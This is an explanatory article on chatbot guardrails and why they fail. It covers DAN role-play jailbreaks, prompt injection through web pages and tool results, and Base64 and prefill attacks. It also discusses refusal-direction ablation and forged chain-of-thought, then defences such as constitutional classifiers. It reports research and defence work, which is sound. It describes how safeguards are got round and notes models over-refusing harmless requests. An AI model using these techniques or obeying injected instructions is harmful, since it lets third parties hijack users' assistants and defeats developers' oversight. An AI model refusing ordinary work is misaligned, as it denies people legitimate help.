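# Bypassed chatbot guardrails and the added risk of tool access

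## What chatbot guardrails and tool access are

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model with a conversational interface. Its developer wants it to answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for working malware. The protections used for this are called guardrails. They include the model's safety training, the instructions that precede each conversation, filters, monitoring, and rules on who may use the system and for what. People have found ways past guardrails since the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. When chatbots could only write text, a person had to read the answer and act on it. Many chatbots now also have tools. Software around the model sends emails, runs code or makes payments based on the model's output, so a guardrail failure can result in an action.

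### How a language model comes to refuse

Developers start with pretraining, in which they adjust a neural network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts well which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. To generate text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions, since the web contains both.

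In instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good replies and train the model further on them so that it learns to answer requests. They then train it on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same prompt, the developer fits a second model to their preferences, and further training shifts the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. In the AI version, a language model compares the answers using a written set of principles. This costs less, and the developer can revise the policy by editing the principles, but must then train the chatbot again.

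Chatbots learn to refuse at both stages of training, because some of the training requests are harmful and the approved reply is a polite refusal. A Time magazine investigation, cited in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), found that OpenAI paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic content so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it. OpenAI also said that it was adding known jailbreaks to ChatGPT's training data and using other chatbots to look for ChatGPT's weak points, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (April 2023).

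A refusal is a trained response, produced by the same next-token process as a recipe or a poem and not by a lookup in a separate list of banned topics. Training makes refusal the probable continuation for certain kinds of request, and jailbreaks exploit the fact that a change of wording can make it less probable.

The company that deploys a model usually places text before the conversation, where the user can't see it. This text, called the system instructions or system prompt, sets the product's name and tone and often adds restrictions. A developer can rewrite it in minutes, but it is still only text given to the model. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a start-up founder, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose all of its instructions, including a rule against disclosing them. Products differ in how much their safety depends on the system prompt. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, the software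 developer Simon Willison contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which strongly resisted harmful prompts without a system prompt, with ChatGPT's image generator, which depended on its system prompt for many kinds of restrictions.

The remaining guardrails sit outside the model. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes filters as detecting and blocking inputs or outputs in categories the vendor has banned in advance. Many filters are safety classifiers, which are separate models that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and block those they classify as harmful. Because the classifier is separate from the chatbot, persuading the chatbot to answer a harmful request does not automatically get the answer past the classifier.

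Monitoring covers many conversations, often after the fact. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025 that the company had prioritised rapid response systems that identify and block attack campaigns. Willison, who is sceptical of most defences in this area, approved of this one because a company that runs its service centrally can watch the entire user base for new attack patterns. It does not protect the first people an attack reaches. Access rules apply to the user rather than the text. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that OpenAI warns or suspends users who repeatedly submit prompts that violate its policies, and may ban them.

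### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its guardrails fail to stop what their makers meant them to stop. According to Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026), Microsoft's threat researchers define it in nearly the same way and add that the consequences depend on what the guardrails were meant to prevent. The term comes from phone owners who "jailbroke" their phones to install apps the manufacturer did not allow. Some jailbreaks unlock only a few requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of them.

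In prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or an image. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line of white text, invisible to human visitors, to his online biography. It asked Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. According to MIT Technology Review, a biography the system later generated credited him with several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

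Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who writes the hostile text. In a jailbreak, the user writes it to get a forbidden result, whereas in a prompt injection a third party writes it and the user is usually the one at risk. The difference matters for access rules because a company can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but a user whose assistant reads an email containing injected instructions has broken no rule. Injected text can also contain a jailbreak.

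Published sources use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison coined it in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases, and he defines it as an attack on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Under that definition, a user who types adversarial instructions into someone else's translation app is also performing prompt injection. In *Not what you’ve signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) named the third-party case indirect prompt injection. Journalists have used "prompt injection" for plain jailbreaking. Two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security. Success rates for "prompt injection" from different sources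 may therefore measure quite different things.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model by itself can only emit text. The text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained. A tool call is structured output in which the model specifies a function and its arguments. Software called the harness provides the model's tools, executes the calls and returns the results to the model.

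For example, an assistant that serves one household might have access to its owner's email, calendar, payments and home camera. The owner could ask it to find and pay the plumber's invoice.

1. The harness has already put a list of functions into the model's context (the text the model works from), with a short description of what each one does and which arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a call in a fixed format, something like `search_email(query="plumber invoice", days=14)`. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet.
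3. The harness recognises the format and runs the search with the owner's mail credentials. This is ordinary software, and unless someone has built a check into it, it runs any valid call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context as text: the plumber's email, with an amount and an account number. The model continues from there.

The owner also asked for a payment, so the model next outputs a call to `send_payment`, and the process repeats. An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step.

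| Function | What comes back to the model | What changes outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| `search_email` | Text of matching messages | Nothing |
| `send_email` | A confirmation | Someone receives a message in the owner's name |
| `read_calendar` | Appointments | Nothing |
| `add_event` | A confirmation | The calendar changes, and guests may get invitations |
| `send_payment` | A receipt | Money leaves the account |
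| `view_camera` | A picture of the room | Nothing, but a picture of the home now sits in the conversation |

The model in this example has no password and does not access any account itself. The effects of its output depend on which accounts, files, devices, money and networks the tools are able and authorised to reach, and on whether the harness asks the owner before it acts. The tools' results enter the same context as the owner's own words. The plumber, or somebody posing as the plumber, wrote the invoice, so it can carry a prompt injection.

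People had built working assistants with tool access by March 2023. *Prompt injection: What's the worst that can happen?* (Willison, 2023) reproduces part of the prompt behind Justin Alvey's prototype phone assistant. The prompt used examples to teach the model how to use tools. In one, a user asks about important unread mail from the last two days, the model writes a one-line command, the software returns a count of messages, and the model turns the count into a sentence. In the demonstration, Alvey asked the assistant aloud to tell a correspondent that all was good from his side, and the assistant reported that it had sent the email.

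### From role-play prompts to plugins

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In December a 22-year-old student, who gave reporters only the name Walker, posted a prompt on Reddit that asked the chatbot to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character who did not have to follow the usual rules. In character, ChatGPT answered questions it otherwise declined. The Washington Post reported that it named a culprit for the Kennedy assassination and offered an opinion of Hitler. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it (the company declined to comment). They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the new versions. Users posted the fifth, which made the role a game with penalties for breaking character, on 4 February 2023. A sixth and a shorter variant followed on 7 February, according to Vice, which also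 saw signs that OpenAI had added more filters.

By then jailbreaking was a hobby, and people shared prompts online. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, opened a site called Jailbreak Chat in early 2023, where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked. He told Metz that getting a model to answer something it would normally refuse felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Shen and colleagues later gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts spanning December 2022 to December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Of the 803 accounts that contributed them, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The count excludes prompts people kept private and relies largely on users' own tags, although three people who checked a sample of 400 agreed closely on which were jailbreaks.

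Some of these prompts got chatbots to give instructions for making weapons, but much of the other output was embarrassing at worst. In March 2024, Willison still thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was the "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into making an ugly remark and publishes it. He did not think he had heard of a real crime that a jailbroken model had made possible.

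On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another. Twelve companies supplied the first plugins. OpenTable's searched for available restaurant reservations, Instacart's could order groceries, and Zapier's worked with Gmail and Google Sheets, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023). OpenAI also supplied its own web browser and Python interpreter. When a user switched on a plugin, its documentation was added to the model's context, much as in the household example, and the model could then call the plugin's API.

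OpenAI restricted the first versions of these tools. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, the interpreter ran without internet access, and only a small group of users got plugins at first. The company's red teamers, people it asks to attack a product before release, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to the plugin.

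Critics almost immediately called the new tool connections a bigger problem than jailbreaking. MIT Technology Review made that comparison and quoted Florian Tramèr, a computer security researcher at ETH Zürich, who expected "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Kai Greshake and colleagues argued that the race to build models into applications had gone ahead without adequate guardrails or safety evaluations. In a demonstration, Greshake hid text on a web page that made the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser produce a sales pitch that appeared to come from a Microsoft employee offering discounted products, and try to get the visitor's credit card details. The visitor only had to open the page. Willison said tools turned prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

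All of them were mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which a stranger takes over someone else's assistant. Users who jailbreak an assistant to misuse its tools got less attention in 2023, although OpenAI warned in its launch post that plugins could help bad actors "defraud, mislead, or abuse others".

According to Kumari, the agents that companies were deploying by late 2026 may have access to business documents, customer records and software tools. Consumer products also gave agents access to personal accounts. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which launched in October 2025, could act on sites where the user had logged in. In a post that Willison reproduced in part, Stuckey recommended using the agent while logged in only for well-scoped tasks on very trusted sites.

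## Why safety training can be talked around

The people who wrote the DAN prompts found them by trial and error and had no theory of why they worked. Chatbots are trained in successive rounds, each with a different aim, and each round adjusts the results of the earlier ones without replacing them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process, which it names competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

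### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Competing objectives are conflicts between refusing and something else the model has learned to do. In one attack, Wei and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with a sentence of cheerful agreement. The model usually follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and developers penalise refusals of harmless instructions. In the model's training text, a refusal rarely follows an eager "yes", so once the reply begins with agreement, it will probably continue with an answer. In another attack, the researchers banned the words that refusals usually contain. Obeying the ban makes the normal openings of a refusal improbable, so the reply tends to start as an answer and continue as one.

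Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training doesn't cover abilities that a model learned in pretraining. These gaps arise because pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. The clearest case in the paper is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to follow an encoded instruction, but its safety training probably included few or no requests in that form. The model answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English.

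To test the theory, the researchers tried 30 methods, including a control that only repeated the request, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, which made the test hard because the companies had used such examples in safety training. They labelled every output by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

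GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. Used alone, the cheerful opening worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4 and never on Claude, while Base64 worked on 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. The best combination of tricks reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, and at least one method worked on each model for every one of the 32 requests. The researchers then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

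Two controls showed that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their oddity. When the researchers replaced the cheerful opening with a bare "Hello!", success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they inverted the ban on refusal words, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, it fell from 25% to zero. This is indirect evidence for the explanation, since nobody outside the two companies could inspect how they had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis.

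More capable models are not necessarily safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64, which protected it from requests encoded that way, while GPT-4 understood them and sometimes complied. However, the most popular role-play prompt of the time was less effective against GPT-4, working on 75% of requests compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The familiar families of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks in circulation belong to a handful of families, and the two failure modes account for them fairly well.

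Role-play mainly exploits competing objectives. The DAN prompt gave the model many instructions for playing a character, which engaged its training to follow instructions. It also required each reply to begin with the character's name, which made a standard refusal less likely to follow.

Users can claim authority in two ways. They may say that a request is for research or teaching, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies under competing objectives because it strengthens the case for being helpful. The model cannot check this claim, and real researchers and teachers make it too. Users may also write text that imitates the developer's system instructions, which exploits a different weakness, the model's poor ability to tell who wrote each part of its input.

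Disguise and translation exploit mismatched generalization. The user puts the request into a cipher, another language or an unusual format, or replaces sensitive words with synonyms or fragments. The attack works only if the model can decode the new form and its safety training did not cover that form.

Gradual escalation spreads a request over several turns, so that no single message looks like the ones the model learned to refuse. Some of the attacks catalogued in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split a harmful question into pieces and have the model put it back together. Both failure modes plausibly contribute, because the pieces fall outside the safety examples and each answer makes a further answer the more natural continuation. This explanation extends the theory of Wei and colleagues, who left conversations of several turns as an open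 question.

An attacker can fill the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with similar requests. Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns, and a long enough pattern works against its training to refuse. The invented replies also look like the model's own earlier ones.

The strongest attacks in the 2023 tests combined several of these techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the same observation and hypothesizes that a model that withstands each technique alone can still fail against several together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. If that is right, developers have to cover combinations of techniques, which grow in number much faster than the techniques themselves.

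### The refusal direction

Wei and colleagues could only observe how closed models behaved, but when a model's weights are published, researchers can also examine its internal computations. As the model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and every layer updates the list. Researchers treat the list as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions that correspond to a concept or a behaviour.

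In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues searched 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters for a direction in the activations tied to refusal. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at different layers and token positions and kept the direction that worked best on separate validation prompts.

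They then intervened in both directions. To remove the refusal direction, they subtracted from every activation *x* its component along *r*, a vector of length one that points in that direction:

*x′ = x − (x · r) r*

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but the intervention sharply reduced refusals and led them to produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

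Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to permanently remove its refusals, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model is below $5. The edited models scored about as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics tests but consistently lower on a truthfulness test. System prompts restored some protection in the Llama-2 family. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it, while the system prompt made little difference for the edited Qwen 7B.

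A person typing into ChatGPT can't edit its activations, so the result is relevant to wording only if a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues examined a string of characters that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B when appended to a harmful request. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The components that contribute most to refusal also shifted their attention from the request to the string. The researchers noted that they had studied only one string on one small model, and they did not test any proprietary models.

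Later work supports the finding in part. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer, and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, some by nearly a right angle. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same proportion, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style in which the model declined. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, as Arditi and colleagues would predict, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

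*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) disagrees more sharply with the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In small Qwen2.5 models, a classifier that used the whole internal state predicted refusal better than the best single direction at each of four sizes. Disabling any one attention head, or a whole attention layer, left refusal intact. Some of the disagreement may arise because the search covered the first few tokens of the reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the tokens just before it. *Minionese* (2026) also cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The single-direction claim now looks too strong as a general description, but the finding that refusal is easy to remove from many open models has held up better.

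Removing refusal does not remove a model's ability to recognise harm. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction persists. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports something similar for the open model OLMo-3. Its representation of moral content formed during pretraining, while its refusal mechanism came largely from later training and had only a weak precursor before then. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals on the test set from 25% to zero, but lowered the model's score on moral judgments only from 75% to 73%. A jailbroken model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, so better recognition of harm would not be enough unless refusal also came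 to depend on it.

### The first few words of a reply

Safety training also mostly changed how a reply begins in two models studied by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models behind them. Using harmful answers to 330 requests, the researchers measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

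The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Safety training can push the first probability close to zero and leave the second close to one. The product is tiny, so the model looks safe in testing, but if anything makes it produce the first token, it will very likely produce the rest.

Qi and colleagues also tested the converse by starting the replies of the pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, with a short apology and refusal. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% of the requests to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the model likely to begin with a refusal.

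The paper gives a convincing explanation for why safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. People who write example replies for training do not write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies that the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets very little practice at recovering from one.

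The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests so the model would stay useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
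| Optimised string after the request, first benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string after the request, second benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling under varied settings, first benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling under varied settings, third benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The deeper training did little harm to the model's general quality, lowering its win rate against a reference model from 51.8% to 49.5%. Optimised strings held up best against the training and still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. The training also failed to stop a person with access to the training process from undoing it with harmful examples.

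An attacker can supply the start of a reply only if the interface allows it, and many consumer chat products don't. Anthropic called such attacks "sometimes effective" in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, in a passage that Willison quotes, and noted that developers could use them through the API. In an ordinary chat window, a user can instead ask the model to begin with an agreeable opening, which connects the shallowness of safety training to the competing objectives described in 2023.

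Describing safety training as "shallow" needs some qualification. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the further a harmful reply runs, the more clearly a model's internal state marks it as harmful. This signal is clear only when researchers insert the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and it hardly appears in the tokens of the reply itself. So the model has the information but mostly fails to use it when picking the next word.

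### Role confusion

Software uses tags to separate a model's context into system instructions, user messages, tool results, the model's replies and, in newer models, the reasoning they write before replying. Developers rely on these tags to establish which parts have authority. A model should obey its system instructions over its user, and treat a web page as information, not orders.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models follow the tags or go by how the text sounds. For their method, CoT Forgery, they had another model imitate the target's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) in a passage that concluded in favour of complying, then put that passage in the user's message. They tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time (the jailbreak figures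 are OpenAI's published ones). Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and 17 to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models.

The style of the forged passages mattered far more than the quality of their arguments. Absurd grounds for compliance, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. The researchers then had another model rewrite each passage to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing. A human reader would take the two versions to mean the same thing, but average success fell from 61% to 10%.

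Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of four open models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five kinds of tag, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The tags had little influence when the style of the text suggested a different role. In a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text. In 200 real conversations across the four models, the classifiers identified text in a user's style as user text 76 to 88% of the time, even inside tags that marked it as a tool result.

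The classifier's score also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group that scored lowest as reasoning to 90% in the group that scored highest. But half of those attempts were the rewritten versions, so this trend largely repeats the restyling result. A separate experiment on prompt injection provides more independent evidence. The researchers hid the same hostile command in web pages that an agent had to summarise and varied only the surrounding text, which in some versions stated that the user had written the command. The success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest.

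The experiments explain why even crude claims of authority can work, and why a jailbreak and a prompt injection can exploit the same weakness. They may also explain the older puzzle of why system instructions lose force as they get longer, since later text in a long system prompt registered less and less as system text. The classifiers cover only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the evidence for the GPT-5 models comes only from their behaviour.

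### Whether the weakness is permanent

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither of their two failure modes. Competing objectives come from the goal of training, not a shortage of data. The feedback training behind InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, penalized drifting away from the pretrained model, so it included a trade-off between safety and continuing text by design. Larger models also gain new abilities, and safety training has to cover each one.

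Ye and colleagues add that patching has a drawback. Developers can train a model to distrust text that looks like forged reasoning, but a model that judges text by its style would then have to distrust its own reasoning too. A model that treats every upload as a possible theft will obstruct users with ordinary files to upload. Models trained to refuse must also distinguish between very similar requests. In June 2026, the security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, described tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix the same code, which she considers legitimate defensive work.

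Patching a model against one kind of attack had already shown its drawbacks in 2023 with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The model had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format, and other methods still worked on all 32 harmful requests.

These gaps may not be permanent. Wei and colleagues wrote about existing methods, and suggested that developers might resolve competing objectives by building human values into pretraining. Ye and colleagues regard reliable perception of roles as unsolved but not impossible. Training on 256 examples considerably reduced the shallowness that Qi and colleagues measured, and newer training goes further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three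 models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, where the effect of safety training has usually faded. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a reply.

Another approach has the model reason about safety rules before it replies. OpenAI researchers proposed a version of this, called deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model that works out what a request is asking for should be less affected by how it is worded. Consistent with this, standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time on OpenAI's recent reasoning models, while a single role-play prompt had worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. The test sets differ and reasoning was not the only thing that changed, so the comparison suggests that reasoning helps but doesn't show how much.

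Reasoning also gives attackers new ways to weaken a refusal, such as forged reasoning. Mia and colleagues list another attack, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which uses long stretches of harmless reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson found that the model's own reasoning could make it either more or less likely to refuse. Forged reasoning worked much less often on the GPT-5 models than on o4-mini, which is progress against an attack that earlier defences handled badly. But a 17% success rate is still a concern, because an attacker can reword the prompt and try again.

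Evidence on the newest models is thin. Mia and colleagues reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks and ran nine of them on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concluded that modern models often resist plain harmful requests better than their predecessors did, but that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. For the largest commercial models, public claims tend to concern the whole product. In June 2026 Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. Willison connected this claim with the company's work on safety classifiers. The claim covers the model and its filters together, so it does not show how often the model's own refusals would fail without the filters.

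## Filters and monitoring around the model

Safety classifiers give a developer another chance to stop a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse. They largely avoid the conflict between helping and refusing that many jailbreaks exploit, because they don't hold conversations and so don't need to be trained to be helpful or stay in character. They can still miss harmful text that is disguised in an unfamiliar way, and they can block harmless text that resembles something dangerous.

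### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), aims to stop universal jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

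The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain English. For example, it forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added a large amount of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the rules and generate a new training set.

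The researchers used this data to train two classifiers, both of them language models. One checks the user's input before the chatbot answers. The other checks the output as the chatbot writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

*L = λ · L_text + Σ L_label(y, p_t)*

where *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, *p_t* is the classifier's estimate after token *t*, and *L_label* grows as the estimate departs from the truth. The sum runs over every token. The term *L_text*, weighted by *λ*, keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, which helps to prevent it from fitting its examples too closely. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software cuts the answer off midway. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, whereas this classifier keeps checking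 until the last one.

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The most successful attackers mainly reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or got very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. An implementation error also let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so the software that acts on a classifier's score needs testing too.

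However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too restrictive to use as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version to block questions about chemical weapons, using a smaller model, a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. In automated tests on attacks unlike those in its training data, the guarded chatbot blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the usable version had faced only automated attacks.

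### Judging the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed a weakness in filters that judge inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers scattered the parts of a request through a long harmless text, or had the chatbot answer in substitute terms that couldn't be understood without seeing the question. These disguises made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that reduced capability less.

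The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of an answer alongside the prompt that produced it. This worked better but took 50% more computing, so they split the work into two stages. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage that needs more computing. A false alarm in the first stage only wastes some computing, so they could make that stage very sensitive.

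In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. A model can still detect harm after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal, so it makes sense that its activations would be useful here. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and an external classifier made less similar mistakes than two external classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination did better than either alone.

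| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 such attacks respectively, so the differences among the last three systems could easily be due to chance. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version, and none got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Bounty participants had also failed to do this against the version without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme succeeded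 against that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak may therefore exist even if bounty participants don't find one.

### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks content. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues set limits on additional false refusals and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Even so, false refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

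The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
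| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic sets the threshold so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls the blocked but mostly harmless requests the safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company would prefer to allow many of these requests, but blocking them makes it less likely that a high-risk one gets through. The categories could also explain the refusals Katie Moussouris described, since looking for unknown flaws is dual use, while fixing known ones is benign.

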